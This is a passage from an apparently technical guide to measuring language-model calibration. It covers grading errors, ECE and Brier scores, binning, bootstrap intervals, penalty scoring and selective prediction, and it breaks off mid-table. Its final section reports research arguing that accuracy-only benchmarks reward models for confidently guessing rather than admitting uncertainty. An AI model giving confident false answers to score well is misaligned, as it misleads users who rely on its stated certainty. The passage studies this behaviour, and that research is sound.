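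Exact-match marking can have a large effect on measured calibration. Suppose that a base model and its tuned version are both 70% confident in their answers and right 70% of the time. If exact match rejects 5% of the base model's right answers and 40% of the tuned model's, their measured accuracies are 66.5% and 42%. The tuned model then looks overconfident by 28 percentage points and the base model by 3.5, although both are perfectly calibrated.

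Answer length can also make a confidence measure look better than it is. String probability falls as answers get longer, and exact match rejects long answers more often, so long answers tend to get both low confidence and a wrong mark, whether or not they are correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that interactions of this kind distort comparisons between confidence measures.

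Accepting any answer that contains the reference is more lenient than requiring an exact match, but it also accepts "Sydney, not Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tried both rules on 141 answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The containment rule rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones.

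### How accurate judge models are

A judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. It can recognise a correct answer such as "Canberra" inside a sentence, and usually detects a "not" that reverses the meaning. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared marking methods with the judgements of four people on each of 450 answers, and found that judge models agreed best with people. The choice of judge still matters. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for two of their question sets but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA, because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human marker.

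In recent checks, judges agreed with people a little over 90% of the time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found a judge to be 92% accurate on short factual answers in a test with 250 questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers from four leading models. It scored all four models higher than the annotators did, by 1.4 points on average.

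Feng and colleagues held judges to a harder standard. Their annotators looked up the facts without seeing the reference answers, so a judge could be wrong because its reference was wrong or incomplete. The table shows the results for 384 answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Marking method | Average credit lost by right answers | Average credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
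| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains the reference | 28% | 6% |
| Judge model, right or wrong | 20% | 3% |
| Judge model, five-point scale | 16% | 7% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise gives the judge a short note based on Wikipedia. The note comes from a search that uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence it. FactForm costs about four times as much as an ordinary judge model and may not be worth the expense where the references are complete and current. The error rates in the table are probably higher than on an ordinary question set, because the sample was balanced to include many answers originally labelled incorrect.

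Human markers disagree too, as Feng and colleagues' two annotators did on 44 of 400 answers (11%). No marking method can match both annotators on such answers, so some of a judge's apparent errors come from questions where the right mark is unclear.

### How marking errors distort calibration

Let a be the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge marks wrong, and l the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The accuracy that the researcher observes is

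observed accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l.

Suppose a judge marks 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right, which is better than most of the results above. If a model gives answers at 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, its observed accuracy will be 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. Even a model that was always right would score only 95%. The table applies the same calculation to a perfectly calibrated model at other levels of confidence.

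| Confidence and true accuracy | Observed accuracy | Apparent overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 86% | 4 |
| 70% | 68% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 32% | −2 |

The distortion is greatest at high confidence, where tuned models tend to give most of their answers. If a tuned model answers with 99% confidence and its base model with 70%, the judge's errors alone make the tuned model look about 3 points more overconfident. A 3-point gap is therefore weak evidence that tuning harmed calibration. A 20-point gap is much harder to explain by the judge's errors, unless the judge rejects far more of one model's right answers than of the other's.

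Marking errors can also change which confidence measure appears best. For example, the sampled confidence in Canberra is 0.70 and the stated confidence is 0.95. Each can be scored by its squared distance from the mark, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correctly marked 1, the squared distances are 0.09 and 0.0025, so the stated confidence does better. If exact match wrongly marks it 0, they are 0.49 and 0.90, so the sampled confidence does better. Feng and colleagues show that, for fixed answers, each marking error shifts the comparison in proportion to the difference between the two confidences. Rejecting a right answer always favours the lower confidence.

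Their pilot study shows how much the marking method can matter. They used exact match to choose between models' stated confidences and several corrected versions. On the 141 answers, the chosen versions were better than the stated confidences by 0.239 in mean squared distance when marked by exact match, but worse by 0.103 when marked by humans. If a system had answered only when its confidence reached 80%, the chosen versions would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the chosen versions were worse by only 0.017 under human marks, a difference that could be due to chance.

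Ilia and Aziz found that marking errors count most against the confidence measures that best separate right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, a measure based on agreement among sampled answers ranked first out of seven when humans marked the answers. Its average rank was 1.5 with good automatic markers and 6.3 with bad ones.

Refusals need their own marking rule. Feng and colleagues excluded abstentions, which were 37 of the 180 answers in their pilot, from the main comparison. When they counted abstentions as failures in the follow-up, the disadvantage grew from 0.017 to 0.051 and was no longer plausibly due to chance. If tuning changes how often a model declines to answer, dropping refusals also means that the base and tuned models are scored on different sets of questions. It is best to choose the rule before marking and to report the number of refusals for each model.

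Few researchers check their markers. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic marking, but only 14 of those compared it with human judgements. A modest check is affordable: with 200 hand-marked right answers and a true rejection rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 points. A researcher who knows both error rates can then estimate the true accuracy by reversing the formula:

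a = (observed accuracy − l) / (1 − s − l).

In the example above, (0.941 − 0.05) / 0.90 recovers the true accuracy of 99%. The error rates may differ between short and long answers and between low and high confidence, so researchers should estimate them separately for the base and tuned models and include enough high-confidence answers in both samples.

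## Computing calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence score and a grade, researchers can measure how well the two agree across the question set. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer the same 100 questions, using only a few levels of confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
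|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Base | 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Base | 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Tuned | 0.70 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Tuned | 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Tuning raises accuracy from 0.68 to 0.75. The base model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the tuned model is overconfident at both of its confidence levels.

### Reliability diagrams, overconfidence and ECE

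A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot each bin's accuracy as a point or bar. If a model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the base model's three points lie on the diagonal, while the tuned model's two points lie 0.15 below it, which means the tuned model is overconfident. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams to tables that meteorologists were using by 1920.

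A plain reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. The tuned model gives 80 of its 100 answers at a confidence of 0.95, so that point should count four times as much as the other. Nakkiran and colleagues add a histogram of the confidences to show this.

Signed overconfidence reduces the diagram to one number. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over n answers

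overconfidence = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ).

This is 0 for the base model and 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for the tuned model. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this sum, but bins cannot cancel each other in ECE, which ignores the sign of each bin's gap. For bins b with n_b answers each,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in b − accuracy in b|.

The base model's ECE is 0, and the tuned model's is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.15. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the overall overconfidence, and the two are equal when no bin errs in the opposite direction from the others, as here. If a model has a large ECE but its overall overconfidence is near zero, it must be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

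ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and mark:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better. Each of the tuned model's 64 correct answers at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.9025. Including the 20 answers at 0.70 brings the sum to 20.0. Dividing by the 100 answers gives the tuned model a score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the base model.

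The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

Forecasters split the Brier score into three parts to see what lies behind it. Let c_b and a_b be the mean confidence and the accuracy in bin b, and a the overall accuracy. Then

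Brier score = Σ_b (n_b / n)(c_b − a_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(a_b − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, discrimination, lowers the score when accuracy differs between bins. The third depends only on the base rate of correct answers. The decomposition is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate part | Brier score |
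|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.0276 | 0.2176 | 0.1900 |
| Tuned | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.1875 | 0.2000 |

The small rise in the Brier score is the net result of three larger changes. Overconfidence adds 0.0225 and weaker discrimination adds 0.0176, while higher accuracy subtracts 0.0301. Correcting the tuned model's confidences to 0.55 and 0.80, as methods such as temperature scaling aim to do, would lower its score to 0.1775, which is better than the base model's.

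The split can also overturn a conclusion drawn from ECE alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared measures of confidence in small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But the agreement measure had twice the discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, whether or not a given answer was right.

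The Brier score has its own weakness because it mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.1875, slightly better than the base model in the example, which is right 68% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this guesser as a baseline, and five of the 15 commercial models it tested did worse. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an extreme case. Llama 3's answers in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language, 0.42, but nearly the best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Most of the answers were wrong, and moderate confidence in a wrong answer adds little to the Brier score. The paper advises against interpreting either measure when accuracy is no better than chance.

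### How definitions change the number

"ECE" can refer to different quantities in different papers. This table shows the results of applying four definitions to the 100-question example. The last row is calculated on the assumption that each question has four options and that the model divides its remaining confidence equally among the three it did not choose.

| Definition of ECE | Base | Tuned |
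|---|---|---|
| Top answer, absolute gaps | 0 | 0.15 |
| Top answer, squared gaps | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Top answer, square root of the mean squared gap | 0 | 0.15 |
| All four options, absolute gaps | 0 | 0.075 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options on MMLU. This tests whether a model gives suitably low confidence to the options it rejects, but it halves the ECE in the example, because the gap on each rejected option is only 0.05. It also makes signed overconfidence useless, because when the four confidences add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 25%, however overconfident the model is in its chosen answers.

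Scoring all the options can reverse the ranking of two models. In the example, the base model's Brier score becomes 0.117 and the tuned model's becomes 0.108, so the tuned model now looks better. Each mistake now counts twice, once for the option the model chose and once for the correct option it didn't choose, which gives more weight to the tuned model's higher accuracy.

Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error, which leaves unclear whether they squared the gaps. Their results suggest that they used absolute gaps. For GPT-3.5's P(True) on SciQ, they report 0.309 for both ECE and the Brier score after rescaling. A model that is always certain and wrong 30.9% of the time would have a mean absolute gap and a Brier score of 0.309, but a mean squared gap of 0.095. Even with absolute gaps, their figures cannot be compared with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which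 cover all the options rather than only the top answer.

The choice of bins also affects the measured error. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, usually into 10 or 15 ranges, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares binning rules on the same confidences. The average ECE was 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins, 0.143 with 10 and 0.156 with 20, compared with 0.141 with 10 equal-count bins. The three sets of confidences ranked in the same order under every rule.

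Wide bins can hide calibration errors. A model that is right 70% of the time, whether it reports a confidence of 0.55 or 0.85, has an ECE of 0.15 if the two confidence levels fall in separate bins. If they share a bin and are equally common, its ECE is 0. Narrow bins avoid this, but each contains fewer answers.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for equal-count bins because a model rarely has less than 25% confidence in its favourite of four options, so the lowest equal-width bins are nearly empty. But equal-count bins work badly when many answers share one confidence. With five bins of 20, the base model's 40 answers at 0.50 would have to fill two bins. If 12 of the 20 right answers happened to land in one bin and 8 in the other, each bin would have a gap of 0.1, and together the bins would add 0.04 to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model.

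Stated confidences pose this problem in practice, since models tend to give numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that using 20 bins instead of ten changed ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms. When a model uses only a few values, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend giving each value its own bin. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this for only one value, adding an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1.

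### Smooth ECE

Because bins have hard boundaries, a tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.5 on every yes/no question and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the questions it gets right and falls to 0.499 on those it gets wrong, a bin boundary at 0.5 puts the right and wrong answers in separate bins, and ECE rises to 0.499.

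Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point t on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between mark and confidence, giving the most weight to answers with a confidence near t:

smECE_σ = ∫₀¹ |(1/n) Σᵢ K_σ(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt.

K_σ is a bell curve of width σ, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. A larger σ smooths more and never raises the result. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore choose the one value of σ at which smECE_σ equals σ, so the user doesn't have to set it. In the 100-question example, smooth ECE is still 0 for the base model and 0.15 for the tuned one, because the tuned model errs in the same direction everywhere.

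Smooth ECE results also need checking before they are compared, because papers may use different settings or different measures. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed σ at 0.05 to stay close to an ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a different measure, also called smooth ECE, smooths the marks instead of the differences.

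The jumps may rarely matter. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram et al. (2024) tested image classifiers and found that binned ECE stayed close to their smoothed version of it. Language models that output round-number confidences are a harder case, because many of those values lie exactly on the usual bin boundaries.

### Why small samples inflate ECE

A calibrated model will rarely match its confidence exactly on a limited set of questions. If it answers 30 questions at 70% confidence, it may get 19 or 23 right instead of 21. ECE counts both results as errors, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. For a calibrated model, the average gap in a bin of n_b answers with true accuracy a is about

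0.8 × √(a(1 − a) / n_b).

Small samples can make tuning look less harmful than it is. If the base model in the example is truly calibrated, its ECE will still average about 0.06 instead of 0 over many fresh sets of 100 questions, and about 0.02 over sets of 1,000. The tuned model's ECE will average about 0.15 at either size, because chance seldom turns its overconfidence into underconfidence. With 100 questions, the measured increase in ECE from tuning is therefore about 0.09 instead of 0.15.

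Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers each. The usual 15 equal-width bins consistently gave it a substantial ECE. Across their simulations, equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width ones, and two further corrections reduced it more:

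- The debiased estimator calculates how large a gap chance would produce in each bin and subtracts it. It worked better for perfectly calibrated models.
- The sweep estimator uses as many equal-count bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. It worked better for miscalibrated models.

A comparison between a calibrated base model and an overconfident tuned one includes both cases, so it makes sense to report both estimators. Some language-model papers have adopted the sweep, including *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). The Brier score needs no bins and does not have this bias, although its calibration component does.

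The bias from small samples is modest for a model that is far from calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 items and found a mean ECE of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The variation between subsets was a bigger problem, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at 50 items.

### Extra noise from ten samples

Sampled confidence adds another source of error, because the confidence itself is an estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives its most likely answer 80% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on 80% of questions. With ten samples per question, that answer will by chance appear ten times on some questions and six on others. The model is right 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. Its measured ECE is about 0.10, and adding more questions will not reduce it. Taking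 50 samples per question lowers it to about 0.045.

The effect is severe in this example because every question has the same true confidence. Still, the noise, like a small question set, tends to inflate the base model's ECE more than the tuned model's, because the base model's answers usually vary more. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that ECE fell with more samples and judged 10 to 20 enough for stable estimates. For comparisons with a base model, repeating that check would be safer than assuming the same number is enough.

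Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, choose the most common answer from one batch of samples and measure its share in a second batch. This avoids the upward bias of using the same samples for both steps and gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability. They prove that the one-batch and two-batch methods agree on easy questions, where one answer dominates, and that the two-batch method gives a lower calibration error on hard ones. The share in the second batch still varies by chance, so that batch must also be large.

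### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of questions. The paired version keeps both models' answers to each question together:

1. From the n questions, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute each model's ECE on the drawn questions, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
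4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Pairing helps because both models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so some of the random variation from question sampling cancels. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions as in the example, the difference in signed overconfidence is 0.15. Its margin of error is about 0.04 if the two models' errors are uncorrelated and 0.03 if their correlation is 0.5. With 100 questions, those margins are about 0.12 and 0.08.

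With 1,000 questions, the interval for the difference in ECE runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.16. It is centred below 0.15 because resampling creates chance gaps in the base model's bins. For the same reason, an interval for the base model's ECE would lie entirely above 0, even though its measured ECE is exactly 0. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which used 1,000 paired resamples for smooth ECE, notes that such an interval need not contain the original estimate. An interval above 0 therefore doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

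The Brier score is an average over questions, so the margin of error on the difference between the two models' scores depends on the standard deviation of the per-question differences in squared error. With 1,000 questions, that margin is about 0.02, which is larger than the example's difference of 0.01. The same data would show clearly that tuning harmed calibration, but not whether it made the Brier score worse.

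Resampling should keep related items together, including the four options of one question and all questions about the same passage. In *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a test with 10,000 questions about 991 medical scans, resampling whole scans gave intervals about 1.3 times as wide as treating every question as independent did.

### Warning signs in a published result

- **No interval or sample size.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap for a later experiment, but their main table of base and tuned models has no intervals. Most of its accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of only 285 questions and margins almost twice as wide as at 1,000. Their average rise of 13 points in ECE is too large to dismiss on those grounds. A change of 0.2 points, such as the one they report when adding the chat template to Qwen3 4B, could easily be chance.
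- **No signed gap.** A model can go from 10 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident without any change in ECE.
- **Pooled question sets.** Michael and colleagues found that 11 models had a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across all their question sets. Behind that average, the models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, but most were underconfident on SciQ.
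- **Different questions for each result.** When Ghosh and colleagues used all the questions available for each measure, stated confidence and sampled agreement had similar ECEs, 0.036 and 0.043. On the 842 questions that had both measures, the figures were 0.037 and 0.070.
- **A Brier score presented as calibration.** ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score. They report both scores as 0.103, and the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination.
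- **No definition of ECE.** Readers need to know which answers the researchers scored, how they formed the bins, and whether they squared the gaps.

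## Measuring how useful the answers are

ECE and the Brier score don't account for how much harm a wrong answer does. A chatbot's mistake matters little to someone settling an argument about football, but it could lead a nurse checking a dose to harm a patient. The nurse would much rather hear that the model doesn't know. Utility measures assign numbers to these harms, which can change which of two models looks better.

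### Penalties and the threshold for answering

Accuracy is the simplest measure of utility. In the 100-question example, the tuned model scores 75 and the base model 68. Abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, so accuracy treats them as equally bad.

Penalty scoring separates them. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

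p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k.

This is above 0 only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so a model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

In practice nobody knows p, so the user has to rely on the model's confidence. The table applies the rule to the example. The last column replaces the tuned model's confidences of 0.70 and 0.95 with its true accuracies at those levels, 0.55 and 0.80.

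| Penalty k | Answer only above | Base | Tuned | Tuned, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | 24 | 25 | 32 |
| 3 | 75% | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 83% | 12 | −16 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −80 | 0 |

At k = 3, the rule keeps only 30 of the base model's answers, those at 0.90. Of these, 27 are right and 3 are wrong, for a score of 27 − 9 = 18. It keeps the tuned model's 80 answers at 0.95, of which 64 are right and 16 are wrong, for a score of 64 − 48 = 16. The tuned model is more accurate overall but slightly less useful.

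At k = 9, the base model's confidence never exceeds the threshold, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. The tuned model still gives its 80 answers and scores −80. If 95% of those answers had been correct, matching its confidence of 0.95, it would have scored 40. Each percentage point of overconfidence lowers the score by 1 + k points per 100 answers, which is why a model with high accuracy can score so badly when wrong answers are heavily penalized.

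Recalibration removes the loss at k = 9, because a corrected confidence of 0.80 falls below the threshold. It changes nothing at k = 3, where 0.80 is still high enough and the tuned model gives the same 80 answers. The base model's small lead at k = 3 comes from discrimination. Its confidence identifies 30 answers that are 90% right, while the tuned model's confidence doesn't distinguish the 16 wrong answers among its 80 from the right ones. At k = 5, recalibration raises the tuned model's score by 16 points, but only better discrimination could add the 12 points that the base model gets.

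A calibrated model can't lose points on average under this rule, because each group of answers it gives is right more often than the threshold requires. When the penalty is high, it gains points only from answers it can identify as nearly certain.

Penalties also make scores noisier. On 100 real questions, the tuned model's score at k = 3 would have a 95% margin of error of about 28 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Reporting scores at several values of k is worthwhile because the tuned model scores higher at low penalties and the base model at higher ones.

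### Selective prediction without a fixed penalty

Researchers often don't know what penalty a future user would choose. They can instead sort the answers by confidence, reject the least confident first, and see how accurate the rest are. An accuracy-rejection curve plots that accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Coverage is the share that remains. Here are four points from the curves for the example, assuming that answers with equal confidence are in random order.

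| Coverage | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 75% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 90% | 80% |

Each row gives accuracy at fixed coverage. The tuned model is better for a user who wants most questions answered, and the base model is better for one who needs only the safest 30%. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead reports the largest coverage at which accuracy is still at least 80%. By this measure, coverage is 60% for the base model and 80% for the tuned one. With a target of 90% accuracy, the base model could answer 30% of the questions and the tuned model none.

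The area under the accuracy-rejection curve averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. Papers abbreviate it to AUARC or AURAC, which is easy to confuse with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, and it is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative.

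| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve rises with accuracy. If confidence were uninformative, rejecting answers would not change the accuracy of the rest, so the area would equal the accuracy. Ranking by confidence therefore adds 0.13 to the area for the base model and 0.04 for the tuned one. A third model that was right 85% of the time and gave every answer the same confidence would have an area of 0.85, higher than either model's, although its AUROC would be 0.5. Tuning can therefore raise this area without making the model's confidence any better at identifying errors.

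Coverage at fixed accuracy has the same weakness. Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google language model, using a version of P(True) as its confidence. AUROC was similar on the unambiguous part of Natural Questions (0.71) and on TriviaQA (0.74), but PaLM could answer only 9% of the Natural Questions set at 80% accuracy, compared with 82% of TriviaQA. Its accuracy when it answered every question was 52% on the Natural Questions set and 73% on TriviaQA, so it had to reject far fewer TriviaQA answers to reach 80%.

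These ranking measures don't detect overconfidence because they use only the order of the answers. On TriviaQA, Cole and colleagues found an ECE of 0.205 for string probability and 0.052 for agreement among samples, but coverage at 80% accuracy was almost the same, at 87.6% and 88.1%. A good ranking is enough for a user who always rejects the lowest-ranked fifth of answers, but a user who accepts any answer with confidence above 90% also needs calibration.

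### Answers that are partly right

The measures so far assume that every answer is right or wrong. Wang and Holmes instead start from a similarity score S(a, y), the utility of giving answer a when y is a correct answer. This allows partial credit and avoids a problem with grouping answers by meaning. If a model is certain of an answer but supports it with a different fact each time, few of its replies have exactly the same meaning, so grouping makes the model appear unsure. With a similarity score that ignores the supporting facts, all the replies get the maximum score when compared with one another.

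Nobody knows the correct answer when the model replies, so Wang and Holmes use the model's own distribution, p(y | x), as its belief about what the correct answer might be. The expected utility of answer a to question x is then

U(a | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) S(a, y).

The best answer is the candidate with the highest expected utility, U. Software can estimate U by scoring a candidate against other answers sampled from the same model and averaging the scores. If the software gives the user one randomly drawn answer, that answer is the only candidate, and the software calculates U for it.

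Take the question of where and in what year Marie Curie was born, with half a point for the city and half for the year. Suppose the model considers three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1867 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warsaw, 1868 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.55 |
| Paris, 1867 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.45 |

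The model should answer "Warsaw, 1867", with an expected utility of 0.75. That happens to be correct, so the realised utility is 1.

The most probable answer doesn't always have the highest expected utility. If the model gave "Paris, 1870" a probability of 0.4, and "Warsaw, 1867" and "Warsaw, 1868" 0.3 each, the Paris answer would have an expected utility of 0.40. Either Warsaw answer would have an expected utility of 0.45, because it would earn half credit if the other Warsaw answer were correct.

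Calibration now means that expected and realised utility agree. Let g(u) be the mean realised utility of all answers whose expected utility is u. The model is calibrated if g(u) = u at every level, and the generalised calibration error is

ECE = average over questions of |g(u) − u|.

A model is overconfident if its realised utility falls below its expected utility. Wang and Holmes write their definition in terms of risk, which is negative utility, but they describe overconfidence as realised risk below expected risk, when it should be above.

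Ordinary ECE is the special case in which S is 1 if two answers mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. Expected utility is then p, the total probability of all the wordings that share the answer's meaning, and realised utility is the usual mark of 1 or 0. Penalty scoring is another special case, in which S is 1 for a match and −k otherwise. Expected utility is then p − k(1 − p), and abstaining is one more candidate answer, with a utility of 0.

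The choice of S can change how a model is judged. Imagine four models that each answer 100 questions like the one about Curie, always with an expected utility of 0.75 and a probability of 0.5 for the exact answer given. Each model's distribution implies 50 fully right answers and 50 half-right ones.

| Model | Fully right | Half right | Wrong | Mean realised utility | Overconfidence, graded | Overconfidence, all or nothing |
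|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.10 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated if only complete answers count, but badly overconfident if users value half-right ones, because its wrong answers are completely wrong. Model D has no graded calibration error even though its distribution gives the wrong frequency for every score. Wang and Holmes derive their measure from a stricter condition, which requires the whole predicted distribution of scores to match the actual one. A model that meets this condition has zero generalised ECE, but a model can also have zero generalised ECE without meeting it, as Model D does.

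An even stricter test would require the probability of every string to match its true frequency. A tuned model would fail it simply by writing longer answers than those in the reference set.

The method depends on the quality of S, which GPT-4o-mini supplied in the question-answering experiments by rating how consistent two answers were. A lenient judge raises both expected and realised utility. If it gives 0.2 to every pair that should score 0, each calibration gap on right-or-wrong questions shrinks by a fifth. Researchers therefore need to use the same S for the base and tuned models, and to publish it.

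### The argument that tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use accuracy, for which the answering threshold is 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps to explain why tuned models still give confident false answers. Some answer always has a chance of being marked right, while "I don't know" has none. So if two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Because developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, they select for guessing.

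The team, mostly from OpenAI, checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a judge model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but even it might score "I don't know" below a reply with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question a threshold t and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the rule above solved for k. A threshold of 75% implies a penalty of 3, although their paper prints 2. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution suits every penalty. A model given the rule can adjust its caution. Researchers can then check, without asking for a probability, whether the model abstains at the right times, which the team calls behavioural calibration.

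Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, comparing two OpenAI models. With no stated scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came more from declining to answer than from knowing less.

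The team also tried a simple check on four stronger models, in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. The results below are for questions without a stated rule. Net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
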